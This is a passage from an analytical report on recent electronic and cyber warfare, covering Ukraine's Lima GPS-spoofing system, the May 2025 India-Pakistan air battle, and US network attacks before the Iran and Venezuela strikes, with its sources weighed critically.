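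The total does not conflict with the air force's separate count of 86 Kinzhals fired in the four years to February 2026. But everyone who has vouched for it works for the Ukrainian military or for Lima's manufacturer, and Kyiv Post describes Alchemist as one of the system's developers. *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that independent confirmation of Lima's results "remains elusive". Missiles can also miss for reasons other than jamming. Missile Matters suggests that sanctions may have forced Russia to use poorer sensors and receivers, which would make jamming look more effective than it is against a well-made missile.

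### Can a transmitter reach a ballistic missile?

A ballistic missile's speed leaves a jammer little time, but its height gives a ground jammer a line of sight to it from far away. The horizon formula used for the Al Kibar raid puts that distance at about 930 km for a missile 50 km up, a height the Iskander normally reaches. Lima's claimed range is much shorter. Alchemist told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was about 200 km against weapons in general, and told *The Kyiv Independent* that it was 300 km against the Kinzhal.

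According to Missile Matters, the jammer's antenna must also point steeply upward, whereas most ground jammers aim near the horizon. The jammer must be in place before launch, since the flight lasts only minutes, and it must keep jamming long enough that the missile can't recover its position before impact. It also needs a lot of power and a radar to follow the missile, which makes it a visible target. The newsletter concludes that such a system is feasible but that open sources don't show whether Ukraine has one.

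Speed protects a missile from simple jamming because a short flight gives inertial errors less time to grow, but it does not protect against a false position that the missile accepts. Spoofing can work only if the missile uses satellite signals. Russian weapons can also navigate by inertial sensors and, in some cases, by images of the ground, but Alchemist says they default to satellites when a signal is available. If Russia switched off the receivers, false satellite signals could not divert the missiles, which would land with their ordinary inertial error. For an Iskander, that error might be 200 meters, which is poor accuracy against a bunker but still close enough to hit the city it was aimed at.

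Russia fired two ballistic missiles at a government building in Kyiv in early 2026, and Night Watch soldiers told the *Wall Street Journal* that Lima had sent both into the Dnipro, the river that runs through the city. h.ua's *Система РЕБ «Ліма» відхилила дві російські балістичні ракети від урядового об'єкта* (2026) reports that phones across Kyiv showed their location as Peru at about the same time. This shows that Lima was on, but not why the missiles missed. A missile aimed at the center of Kyiv could land in the river after only a small error, which either jamming or poor guidance could have caused. Several Ukrainian and Western experts told the newspaper that systems like Lima can disrupt ballistic attacks, but h.ua doesn't report that they had examined this attack.

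The Kyiv Independent describes the Iskander as a problem for Lima, but Alchemist says Lima has increased the missile's miss distance from about 10 meters to between 100 meters and over a kilometer. Jamming could explain the lower end of that range, but the upper end would require spoofing or very poor sensors.

### The two Oreshniks

The boldest claim is about the Oreshnik, a much larger ballistic missile that releases six warheads, each of which splits into six smaller pieces. On 11 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Lima had diverted two Oreshniks on the night of 24 May. According to 24 Канал's summary of the report, one came down on a group of garages near Bila Tserkva, 80 km south of Kyiv, and the other broke up over Russian-occupied Donetsk.

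Reporters found wrecked storage units at the Bila Tserkva impact site, and six of the missile's pieces landed on the grounds of an abandoned factory nearby, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Launched Two Oreshnik Missiles on May 24, First Fell Near Donetsk*. The warheads contained no explosives. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) thinks Russia was most likely aiming at the town's disused airport, which would mean the missile missed. A retired Ukrainian colonel thought the target was Kyiv. Vladimir Putin said that Russia had deliberately hit a "shed" to see how the warheads landed, according to 24 Канал's *Ударили "Орешником" по "сараю" намеренно* (2026). He had an embarrassing result to explain, but nobody can measure the missile's accuracy without knowing its aim point.

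The second missile is less certain. Webcam footage from Donetsk shows objects falling north of the city, but Ukraine's air force at first confirmed only one launch. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s $30m terror missile keeps missing* (2026) suggested that the objects might have been discarded stages of the Bila Tserkva missile, because they fell seconds before that missile's warheads. United24 Media's *Ukraine Opened Russia’s Notorious Oreshnik Missile. Here’s What’s Inside* puts the gap at 17 minutes, which would make discarded stages unlikely. It also reports that President Zelensky later confirmed two launches. Militarnyi treats the Donetsk missile as a failed launch. If it was heading for the Kyiv region, it came down about 600 km short, far beyond the reach of any Lima station near the capital. A station nearer the front might have affected it, but the published accounts don't mention one.

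The Oreshnik's design also counts against the claim. 24 Канал says false corrections reached the missile's control surfaces in the last part of its flight. But Hoffmann, quoted in Euromaidan Press, says the warheads simply fall after the missile releases them. Lima could have diverted them only by misleading the missile before release, high above the earth and probably far from Kyiv. It is also unclear whether the Oreshnik uses satellite navigation at all. Russia based it on the RS-26, a nuclear-capable missile, and long-range nuclear missiles typically rely on inertial guidance. Militarnyi's *Oreshnik Missile Lacks Warhead Guidance System* says investigators found a gyroscope from its inertial system. Neither that article nor United24 Media's account mentions a satellite receiver.

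That gyroscope may explain the misses even if Lima had no effect. The Moscow Times (2026) describes leaked letters in which a Russian factory said it could no longer test the part, a 1970s design, because the test equipment had worn out and nobody could replace it. Researchers who published the letters say that a half-degree error in the missile's course could make it miss by dozens of kilometers. Hoffmann had also judged the Oreshnik inaccurate based on its first strike, in November 2024, nine months before Ukraine deployed the upgraded Lima around Kyiv. Together, an inaccurate missile and a failed launch explain the night of 24 May better than Lima does.

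The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, has its own doubts about the *Times* report. Its *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) warns that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation. It adds that Russia's ground-based navigation signals still reach Ukraine and are very hard to jam, so it would be surprising if Russia's most expensive missiles didn't use them.

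### Bigger antennas, new software

Russia's main countermeasure has been a better antenna. An ordinary antenna receives signals from all directions. A controlled reception pattern antenna has several elements, and the receiver works out a signal's direction by comparing how it arrives at each one. It can then block signals from a jammer's direction while still receiving those from satellites elsewhere in the sky. An antenna with n elements can generally block n − 1 directions, so one with four elements can block three jammers. Defenders used to respond by setting up more jammers than the antenna had elements.

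In late 2024 Ukrainian troops began to find Chinese-made antennas of this kind in Russian missiles and drones, according to h.ua. Russia's antennas have gone from 4 elements to 8, then 16 and now 32. The Kyiv Independent reports that Chinese developers also wrote software to help the antennas work when there were more transmitters than elements.

Night Watch and Cascade studied the wreckage and produced an upgrade, Lima Quant, in about three months. Alchemist says it stops the antenna from detecting where the false signal comes from. He also describes a third kind of signal, which he calls a cyberattack, that puts bad data in the receiver that stays there after the missile flies out of range. If he is right, Lima combines electronic and network attack, as Bronk had suggested an aircraft might do against an air defense radar. Skoretsky says nobody had previously suppressed antennas with 16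 or 32 elements, especially at such distances.

Three months is fast for a weapons program, but fielding an upgrade takes more time after it is developed. Ukraine deployed Lima Quant around Kyiv in August 2025, so the new antennas may have had the advantage for half a year or more. Russia has also repeatedly improved the inertial sensors in its Shahed attack drones, so they depend less on satellites. The contest over small radio-controlled drones is different because they need a link to their pilots as well as a position.

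### The price, and the missiles that got through

Lima's supporters compare it with Patriot, the American air defense system that Ukraine relies on to shoot down ballistic missiles. Euromaidan Press puts Lima's cost at 1 percent of Patriot's. That somewhat understates Lima's cost, because Alchemist says it takes 32 stations to cut a Kinzhal off from its satellites. He estimates that covering the whole country against drones and missiles would cost $1 billion, plus another $800 million for ballistic missiles, a total he equates with the price of two Patriot systems.

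A single Patriot interceptor of the latest type costs roughly $4 million, so $800 million would buy about 200. Ukraine can't get enough interceptors and can use each one only once, while a Lima station can transmit night after night. If the claims about the Kinzhal are even half right, Lima is a bargain. But an interceptor can destroy a missile in the air, while a diverted missile still lands somewhere. Diverting it works well over open country, but in a city a miss of 144 meters may only change which building the missile hits.

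Lima also causes problems for Ukrainians. It can stay on for much of the day during long alerts, and drivers in Kyiv have gone back to paper maps. One Ukrainian drone officer told the *Wall Street Journal* that Lima sometimes interferes with Ukraine's own drones.

Many missiles and drones still get through. On the night of the two Oreshniks, Russia fired 90 missiles, 36 of them ballistic, and 600 drones. Ukraine said it shot down or jammed 55 missiles and 549 drones, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026). That leaves 35 missiles and 51 drones. At least two people died in Kyiv, and the attack damaged at least 40 sites there. Lima's contribution can't be determined from the air force's count, which combines interceptions with jamming. The *Wall Street Journal* noted that Russian ballistic missiles had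 repeatedly broken through Kyiv's defenses in 2026, and the experts it consulted agreed that Lima could not replace Patriot.

### Drones that end up in NATO countries

A spoofed weapon can also land in a country that isn't fighting. Several of the long-range drones Ukraine sends north toward Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic have crossed into NATO territory. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that one exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May 2026. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 patrolling for NATO shot down another over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone thought to have come from Ukraine. A drone alert the next day sent people in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, into shelters and closed the airport.

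Lithuania blames Russian spoofing from Kaliningrad, a piece of Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. It counted 36 spoofing transmitters there in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 km. It says Russia is steering the drones into NATO airspace. The interference increases when Ukrainian drones head for Russian targets, but it would also increase if Russia were only trying to protect its ports and didn't care where the drones went. Pushing a drone off course is easier than guiding it to a chosen country, and Livingstone's report gives no evidence that Russia picked the places where the drones fell.

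The danger of escalation doesn't depend on Russia's intent. A country with an unknown drone overhead has minutes to decide whether to shoot, and may not know who launched the drone or why it is there. NATO has condemned the incidents and sent up jets, but it has not threatened to retaliate, and no member has invoked Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. If a diverted drone killed people in a Baltic city, the allies would have to assign blame for a weapon Ukraine launched and Russia sent off course, and Russia could say it was only defending itself.

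## India and Pakistan, May 2025: networked fighters against a better-known aircraft

Early on 7 May 2025, Pakistan shot down at least one Indian Rafale, a French-made fighter that no air force had lost in combat. Pakistan's pilots flew the Chinese J-10C, which was new to combat, and fired from so far away that the Indian pilots apparently thought they were safe. Pakistan's main electronic achievement was to connect its own sensors rather than to attack India's, though many commentators took the result as a victory of electronics over aircraft.

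The fighting followed the killing of 26 people by militants in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck nine sites it linked to militant groups. Shah and Patel's Reuters report, *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (2025), reconstructs the air battle from interviews with eight Pakistani and two Indian officials, all anonymous. CHPM, a Swiss institute for military history, published a longer study in January 2026.

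### From first detection to impact

According to the Swiss study, as reported in The Week's *‘Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor’* (2026), Pakistan first detected the Indian formations shortly after midnight. It used ground radars and an Erieye, a Swedish-made radar aircraft that was circling near Peshawar, well behind the front. Over the next 20 minutes Pakistan sorted the formations into eight groups totaling 60 aircraft, 14 of them Rafales, and about a dozen more joined later. Pakistan had ten fighters on patrol and launched another 32. It sent most of them east, where 24 Pakistani fighters faced 28 Indian aircraft.

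Air Chief Marshal Zaheer Sidhu, the head of Pakistan's air force, told his staff to target the Rafales. Data Link 17, a system Pakistan had developed itself, then passed the Erieye's radar picture to the J-10Cs closer to India. Experts told Reuters that this let the J-10Cs switch off their own radars. A fighter that tracks a target with its own radar usually sets off a warning in the target's cockpit, but a pilot who picks up the signal from a distant radar aircraft can't tell from it which fighter is about to shoot.

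The J-10Cs fired the PL-15, a Chinese air-to-air missile. If it averaged one kilometer per second, it would take 200 seconds to cover 200 km, and a jet at 900 km/h could move 50 km in that time. On a long flight, another radar therefore has to track the target and send the missile corrections until the missile's own small radar can take over. If that radar came on 20 km from the target, the pilot would have about 20 seconds to react. The Indian pilots had only seconds, according to the Swiss study as reported by The Wire, an Indian news site. Layton's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, written for the Australian air force, puts the warning at less than a minute.

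Nobody has shown publicly that the J-10Cs kept their radars off or that the Erieye guided the missiles. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, treats both as speculation consistent with the result. Missile Matters' *Operation Sindoor* reports that the J-10C's radar can track targets beyond 145 km, the range usually given for the export version of the PL-15. The fighter might therefore have managed a long shot alone, so the network is a better explanation for the surprise than for the distance. The radar on the JF-17, Pakistan's other fighter with this missile, reaches only 100 to 120 km, so that aircraft would have needed help to fire at the missile's full range.

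### Confirmed losses and claimed ones

Pakistan claimed six victories. The table compares the list in the Swiss study with the evidence that outsiders have found.

| Aircraft | Pakistan's claim | Evidence of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rafale | 3 | One, from wreckage marked BS001 and from French officials |
| Su-30MKI | 1 | France's air chief said he had seen evidence of a lost Sukhoi; wreckage includes an ejection seat used in both this type and the MiG-29 |
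| MiG-29 | 1 | The same ejection seat |
| Mirage 2000 | None | Wreckage of one |
| Large drone | 1 | None in these accounts |

The best-supported figure for Indian losses is three aircraft. Ganguly and Warren (2025) write that observers widely accept that India lost at least three and possibly four. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026, counts a Rafale, a Su-30MKI and perhaps two or three others. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found evidence for up to four. It reports that Pakistan claimed six jets and no drone, so the wrecked Mirage could be the sixth.

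The cause of each loss is less certain. Debris proves that Pakistan fired PL-15s, but India points to unexploded ones on its soil as proof that some missed. A retired Indian general thinks HQ-9 missiles fired from the ground are a more likely cause, and the Stimson Center doesn't rule out friendly fire. The Swiss study also says a ground battery fired at Indian fighters. But US officials told Reuters that J-10s had shot down at least one Rafale, and they had less reason than either side to favor a Chinese aircraft.

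India admitted on 31 May 2025 that it had lost aircraft but gave no number and rejected Pakistan's figure of six. The dispute revived in November 2026, when the trade publication FlightGlobal listed 32 active Indian Rafales in its annual directory, down from 35 the year before, according to Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026). India had bought 36, and Indian officials pointed to a June maintenance tender covering all 36, which IANS's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) presents as proof that India lost no Rafales.

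Neither document settles the matter. *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, acknowledges that the directory relies on sightings, flight tracking and public records, and gives no reason for the drop. Aircraft can leave such a list without being shot down. The tender shows how many aircraft India asked a contractor to support, but it can't account for the wreckage or the French officials' statements.

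### Why the Indian jets were within reach

Indian officials mainly blame bad intelligence. They told Reuters that the Rafale pilots believed the PL-15 could reach only about 150 km. Pakistani officials say the missile that hit the Rafale came from about 200 km away, Indian officials say it came from even farther, and Layton puts the distance at about 180 km. A missile that reaches 200 km instead of 150 threatens nearly 80 percent more airspace. A fighter 100 km inside Pakistan could use it to hit a jet 100 km inside India.

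The Aviationist cautions that a missile's range varies with the height and speed of the aircraft that fires it, the target's direction and the quality of the guidance. The 150 km estimate could therefore have been reasonable for some shots but wrong for this one. Pakistan may also have had a better version of the missile than the usual export model. Blaming intelligence suits India because it spares the Rafale and its pilots, but Pakistani officials agree that the missile's range surprised India.

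India's rules of engagement may also have put its jets at risk. On the first night India avoided Pakistani military targets, including the radars and missile batteries that could threaten its aircraft, to signal that it didn't want a wider war. India's defense attaché in Indonesia later said that it had lost aircraft "only because of the constraint given by the political leadership". Senior Indian commanders deny that politicians interfered, and the Swiss study suggests the armed forces may have set the limits themselves. Ladwig finds no direct evidence of a political order but thinks the choice of targets strongly suggests that India wanted to control escalation.

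Those rules explain why Pakistan's defenses were intact, but not why the jets stayed near them after releasing their weapons. According to the Swiss study, some crews stayed to guide their bombs, and one formation entered Pakistani airspace at very low altitude. The Stimson Center and Layton, however, say no crewed aircraft crossed the border. Missile Matters says the jets were probably patrolling against a Pakistani counterattack. It and the Swiss study both suggest that India may not have expected Pakistan to fire at aircraft inside India. If so, the pilots misjudged Pakistan's willingness to shoot as well as the range of its missile.

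Jamming is the hardest explanation to check. Five Pakistani officials told Reuters that an electronic assault on Indian sensors and communications had reduced the Rafale pilots' awareness of what was around them. The two Indian officials denied that Pakistan had blinded the Rafales or jammed Indian satellites, but conceded that Pakistan appeared to have disrupted the Sukhoi, whose systems India is now upgrading. That admission is the best public evidence for the jamming, because it embarrasses India. According to the Swiss study, intensive jamming also hampered Indian pilots, including those in Rafales, but Modern War Institute (2025), based at the US Military Academy, considers Pakistan's claims unverified.

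The Rafale's loss can be explained without jamming. Pilots who think they are out of range and get less than a minute's warning can lose an aircraft even if all their equipment works. Jamming may have contributed more to the probable loss of the Su-30MKI, but no public account connects the two.

### Connecting sensors is not attacking them

Pakistan's success over Kashmir and Punjab came mainly from completing its own kill chain, whereas the argument for electronic and network attack is about breaking the enemy's. Data Link 17 would have helped the J-10C pilots in the same way if every Indian radar and radio had worked perfectly. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Reuters that "the side that had the best situational awareness" won. An air force can gain that advantage through an attack that makes the enemy see less, but it can also gain it by seeing more itself.

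Keeping the fighters' radars off denied India information by hiding the fighters, much as stealth does, rather than by attacking India's receivers. A jamming technique may fail once the enemy changes its radar, but a link between one's own aircraft doesn't depend on a flaw that the enemy can fix. Relying on that link gives the enemy more to attack, though, because the fighters lose their picture of the airspace if the radar aircraft or the radio link fails. Layton concludes that air forces must now counter these distant radars as well as the ones on enemy fighters.

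Building such a network can be difficult for India because it buys aircraft from many countries, and their systems don't easily share data. *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (Peri, 2025) gives the example of India's own light fighter, the Tejas. The European company MBDA would let India fit its Meteor missile only if the jet had an Indian or European radar, because integration meant sharing sensitive details. India chose an Israeli radar in 2018, and the plan collapsed. Pakistan had also mixed suppliers, linking Chinese fighters to a Swedish radar aircraft, but had fewer combinations to manage. An Indian general accused China of giving Pakistan live information during the fighting, but he offered no evidence, and Pakistan denied it.

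The PL-15's range was a matter of ordinary weapon performance. Its two-pulse motor pushes it past five times the speed of sound. RUSI notes that this speed would probably let it arrive first if a Chinese and a Western fighter fired at each other simultaneously. With a shorter-ranged missile, Pakistan's pilots could have seen the Rafales through their network but been unable to hit them.

The battle therefore supports Greenert's "payloads over platforms" better than it supports jamming over speed and stealth, since he wanted longer-ranged weapons on plain airframes. The Rafale's maneuverability never came into play, as Modern War Institute points out, but its radar cross-section probably mattered. Missile Matters argues that Pakistan couldn't have tracked an F-35 at similar distances. By the fourth-root rule, a radar that can track an ordinary fighter at 200 km could track one with a hundredth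 of the cross-section at only about 63 km, regardless of its data link.

Pakistan's success in the air didn't stop the raid either. According to the Swiss study, Indian weapons hit at least two buildings at Muridke and destroyed at least one at Bahawalpur, the two targets deepest in Pakistan.

### How India had adapted by 10 May

India suspended crewed flights for two days, according to Layton. On 8 May it attacked Pakistan's air defenses with Harpy and Harop drones, which circle until they find a target and can home in on a radar's signal. It probably used Banshee target drones as decoys, much as Israel had used drones over Lebanon in 1982. Pakistan acknowledged four wounded soldiers and partial damage to equipment. India said it had knocked out a radar at Lahore and destroyed another in a second round of attacks the next night. The Swiss study credits India with disabling at least two early-warning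 radars, at Chunian and Pasrur. The Stimson Center had found no commercial satellite images confirming strikes at either site.

Even the Indian attacks that missed may have helped, because Pakistani crews who feared the drones may have used their radars less, as Serbian crews did in 1999. Pakistan also sent hundreds of drones over the border, partly to make India switch on its radars and reveal their positions. By then India, like Pakistan, was benefiting from a network of its own. Ladwig reports that India's air defense network combined cameras, intercepted signals and civilian reports with limited use of radar, so it could follow the drones without exposing many of its sites. Indian guns and jammers stopped most of the smaller drones.

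Early on 10 May, India struck Pakistani air bases, and it launched a second wave at about 10:00. Its jets stayed deep in Indian airspace and hit targets up to 200 km inside Pakistan. They fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, along with slower SCALP cruise missiles and Rampage ballistic missiles. Layton counts 15 BrahMos. Officials on both sides told Reuters that the BrahMos had repeatedly got through Pakistan's defenses. One of the aircraft that carried it was the Su-30, which Pakistan had reportedly disrupted on the first night.

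Accounts of the damage differ. The Swiss study says India put Sargodha, a major fighter base, out of action by hitting the intersection of its runways. Satellite images showed repairs there the next day, and the analyst Jeffrey Lewis judged that the bases had suffered "some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them". Pakistan's military said it had intercepted the missiles and lost nothing, according to Small Wars Journal's *Technological Discord and Tactical Misjudgment* (2025), but satellite images show damaged runways and hangars.

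The Swiss study concludes that by that morning India had air superiority over a significant part of Pakistan. In *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, a Pakistani critique, Bilal (2026) says the study reads like an amplification of India's narrative. Adrien Fontanellaz, who wrote the study, later published *Operation Sindoor in the Context of Air Warfare in the 2020s* (2026) with CAPSS, an Indian air power institute, so the concern about his independence is reasonable. But the study calls the first night a decisive tactical victory for Pakistan, and the Stimson Center and Layton, who have no obvious stake, also found that India did much better on 10 May.

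Judging by results, Pakistan's advantage in the air lasted one night. The Stimson Center found virtually no observable damage to Indian forces after that. Once India knew how far the PL-15 could reach, it kept its fighters out of what CAPSS's *Beyond the Kill Zone* calls the missile's "kill zone". This needed no new equipment, though the missile could still have shot down any Indian jet that came close enough. CAPSS adds that India's long-range S-400 air defense missiles forced Pakistani jets to fly low and stay back. But India also dropped its restraint about military targets at about the same time, so it's unclear from the better result on 10 May whether misjudging the missile's range or the rules of engagement had mattered more on 7 May.

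India says it also shot down a Pakistani radar aircraft from about 300 km away, which would have removed a central part of the network, but it has published no images of wreckage. Indian and Pakistani officials told Reuters that an Indian strike had hit another radar aircraft in a hangar, probably at Bholari air base, where satellite images show damage. The FlightGlobal directory that lists 32 Indian Rafales also lists seven Pakistani Erieye radar aircraft, down from nine, but this count has the same weaknesses as the Rafale count.

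Peri reports that after the conflict Pakistan was considering buying Chinese KJ-500 radar aircraft and 40 J-35 stealth fighters. India is working on a network like Pakistan's and plans to buy 114 more Rafales for about $39 billion.

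## Venezuela and Iran, 2025 and 2026: cyber and electronic attack before the bombs

Between June 2025 and February 2026, the United States opened three operations by attacking its enemies' sensors and networks. In Operation Midnight Hammer, it bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In Operation Absolute Resolve, it captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Operation Epic Fury, a war against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. The first two operations were over within hours, and neither Iran nor Venezuela shot down an American aircraft. In the third, Iran was still shooting down American drones more than six months after the top US general said Iran could no longer see or respond effectively.

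### One node for three nuclear sites

Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on three Iranian nuclear sites early on 22 June 2025, took 25 minutes. Six B-2 stealth bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and a seventh dropped two on the plant at Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at the third site, Isfahan. These details come from *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

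The role of hacking became public in early 2026, when the cybersecurity news site The Record published *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). Several anonymous US officials said that US Cyber Command operators had attacked a separate military system connected to the three sites, and that this helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at the American aircraft. The operators used intelligence from the National Security Agency to target an "aim point", their term for a mapped node on a network, such as a router or a server. The officials would not say what kind of device it was, and The Record withheld other details at their request.

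They did say that this was easier than breaking into a military system at one of the nuclear sites. The likely reasons are that a fortified site's computers sit behind its guards and walls, and its defenders have every reason to keep them off outside networks, while a missile battery's warnings and orders pass through equipment that other units share. An intruder can disrupt that equipment without entering the battery's own computers, and a single intrusion may affect several sites. Still, one official said that going "upstream" in this way "can be extraordinarily hard" against Iran, China, Russia or North Korea, because the attacker has to find the one component whose failure matters.

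An upstream attack may also do little against a battery that has its own radar and permission to fire, as Serbian batteries had in 1999. The officials did not say how Iranian crews got permission, or whether any crew tried to fire and couldn't. Like the 2007 reports about Syria, their account comes from anonymous officials who spoke to one outlet. It is stronger because General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said publicly right after the raid that Cyber Command had supported the bombers. His statement confirms that the command took part, but not what it achieved.

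### What else protected the B-2s

Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days when the B-2s arrived. On 13 June, about 200 Israeli fighters attacked more than 100 targets, including air defenses, and Israel killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' air defense forces. The next night, more than 70 Israeli fighters spent two and a half hours over Tehran. According to FPRI's chronology, Israel struck radars, missile batteries or the factories that made them almost every day after that. On the afternoon of 21 June, hours before the American raid, it hit radar sites near Ahvaz in the southwest.

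Israel flew about 1,500 sorties during the 12-day war without losing a crewed aircraft, though many of its fighters were non-stealthy F-15s and F-16s. Their survival weakens the case that either stealth or hacking explains why the B-2s survived. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* finds that Israel won air superiority in less than four days. It contrasts Iran with Ukraine, which scattered and moved its air defense batteries so that Russia could suppress them but not destroy them. FPRI (2025) concluded after the war that Iran's air defenses would have to improve dramatically to contest a modern air force.

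The network attack may have mattered most at Fordow, where the air defenses could have been in better condition than those at Natanz and Isfahan. Israel had already bombed those two sites, but it had no weapon that could reach the buried plant at Fordow and apparently left it alone until after the American raid. The comparison is an inference, because the published accounts don't describe the state of each site's batteries.

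The network attack could not have replaced the B-2, which was the only aircraft that carried the 30,000-pound bomb. Israel's heaviest bunker-busting bomb weighed 5,000 pounds. Stealth, nine days of Israeli bombing and the network attack all reduced the danger to the B-2s, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The network attack probably reduced a risk that was already low, and it needed to last only a short time.

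### Slow helicopters over Caracas

The raid on Caracas is a better test of the argument because its most important aircraft were neither fast nor stealthy. In the early hours of 3 January 2026, Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters carried special operations troops into the city, where they captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. According to Modern War Institute, more than 150 American aircraft took part, only one was hit, and all survived. Venezuela had long-range S-300 missiles, medium-range Buks and the Pechora-2M, a modernized version of the SA-3, the type of missile that shot down an F-117 over Serbia.

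US officials gave partial accounts of the electronic side of the raid. Caine said that as the force approached the coast, Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for it. President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out because of "a certain expertise". On 24 January the *New York Post* published an interview in which he credited a secret weapon he called "The Discombobulator". Three days later, the *New York Times* reported that Cyber Command had attacked the power grid, disabled radars and disrupted radios, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*.

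The force also included more familiar equipment, such as Growler jamming aircraft and F-35s, which have their own jammers. Modern War Institute cites reports that agents inside Venezuela had put jammers in place before the troops arrived. It considers the Growlers' contribution the part of the raid most relevant to a larger war.

The blackout drew the most attention, but Venezuela's grid had been failing for years. Louise Marie Hurel, who studies cyber conflict, notes in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* that a single dam supplies 70 to 80 percent of the country's electricity. The government had declared power emergencies in 2010, 2013 and 2016. In 2019 at least 18 states lost power. Maduro blamed an American cyber attack, but most experts blamed decay and a fire on the lines from the dam. An attacker wouldn't need a sophisticated weapon to turn off such a grid, though good timing would matter.

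The United States probably caused the blackout, since an accidental one at the moment of the raid would be a remarkable coincidence. It could have done so by hacking or with graphite bombs, which scatter conductive fibers over power equipment to short-circuit it. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* says that the United States did not bomb the country's electrical infrastructure as it had in Iraq in 1991 and 2003. But CSIS examined images of only four sites, and graphite bombs leave much less visible damage than explosives.

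They found that the attack had destroyed a building that probably held emergency generators at Fort Tiuna, the military complex where Maduro was reportedly living. A bunker with its own generator still has electricity after a hacker turns off the city's power, so the strike suggests that the planners wanted the power off at Fort Tiuna whatever happened to the grid.

Hurel argues that cyber attack supported the raid but did not decide it. Even if hackers caused the blackout, the helicopters still needed the air defenses disabled, and jamming or bombs could do that whether or not the city had power. She thinks network attack is more useful for studying a target beforehand and for spreading confusion at the start. Her argument about the blackout is convincing, but if the later reports about disabled radars are correct, hackers also helped with the part of the mission she considers decisive.

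### Missile launchers parked in the open

Satellite images suggest a simpler explanation for much of the success, which is that Venezuela left its air defenses exposed. A Buk launcher was parked without camouflage at La Carlota air base in Caracas. Another reportedly stood between two warehouses on a pier at La Guaira, the port north of the city. A third air defense unit was visible at Higuerote airport in the days before the raid, though clouds hid part of that site afterward. CSIS blames the exposed positions on poor training and years of neglect, corruption and low morale. The crews had months of warning as American forces gathered nearby.

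American forces bombed enough of these units to open a corridor and left many other sites alone. They also fired at least one anti-radiation missile, which exploded near an apartment block and killed a woman. The pattern of strikes suggests that the helicopters came in from the east, hid from radar behind the mountains and left to the north.

Some of the sites that US forces did not bomb were probably too far from the corridor, and others may not have worked. RUSI points out that nobody outside Venezuela knows how many of its Russian and Chinese systems were operational. The number matters because it would be a great success for jamming or hacking if dozens of working batteries had stayed silent while American aircraft flew past. CSIS attributes the slow Venezuelan response to command posts "heavily degraded by electronic warfare and possibly cyber". It seems right to be more confident about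 electronic warfare, since the presence of jamming aircraft is public and the details of the hacking are not.

The same uncertainty applies to the JY-27A, a Chinese radar advertised as able to detect stealth aircraft. Modern War Institute writes that it "evidently failed" to live up to a claimed range of up to 150 miles. The raid doesn't show this, because the radar may have been broken, switched off, jammed or bombed, or its crew may have detected aircraft but had no one to report them to. Like the P-18 in Serbia, it is a long-wavelength radar, so at best it could have warned the defenders, not guided their missiles. Its ability to detect stealth aircraft was also irrelevant to the helicopters, which were hidden behind terrain.

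### The "first movers" over Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on the morning of 28 February 2026. Two days later, Caine told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", "disrupting and degrading and blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate, and respond". More than 100 aircraft followed in a single wave, and American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Caine said the combined strikes had produced "local air superiority". The quotations are from the Department of War's transcript of the briefing, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

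Space Command's part probably included jamming satellite links. Charles Galbreath of the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank that promotes air and space power, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran*) that he suspected Iran's commanders used satellite communications, which the United States would want to block. The Space Force's electronic warfare units also supported the B-2s in 2025, and the service has a small portable jammer called the Remote Modular Terminal. Officials have not said which systems they used against Iran in either year.

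The most specific account of a cyber effect concerns the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, the CIA passed a human source's report of his location to Israel, which already had access to Iranian traffic and security cameras. The attackers also disrupted mobile phone towers near his compound to keep warnings from his guards. The disruption had to last only for the minutes before the bombs arrived. The hacked cameras helped find a target, as the photographs from a stolen laptop had in Syria.

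Elsewhere, it is harder to tell what caused an effect. Iran's government often shuts down the internet during a crisis, and it did so again when the attack began. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, warns that such shutdowns can hide disruption by outside hackers. If an Iranian network went down, Cyber Command, bombs or Iran's own government could have caused it.

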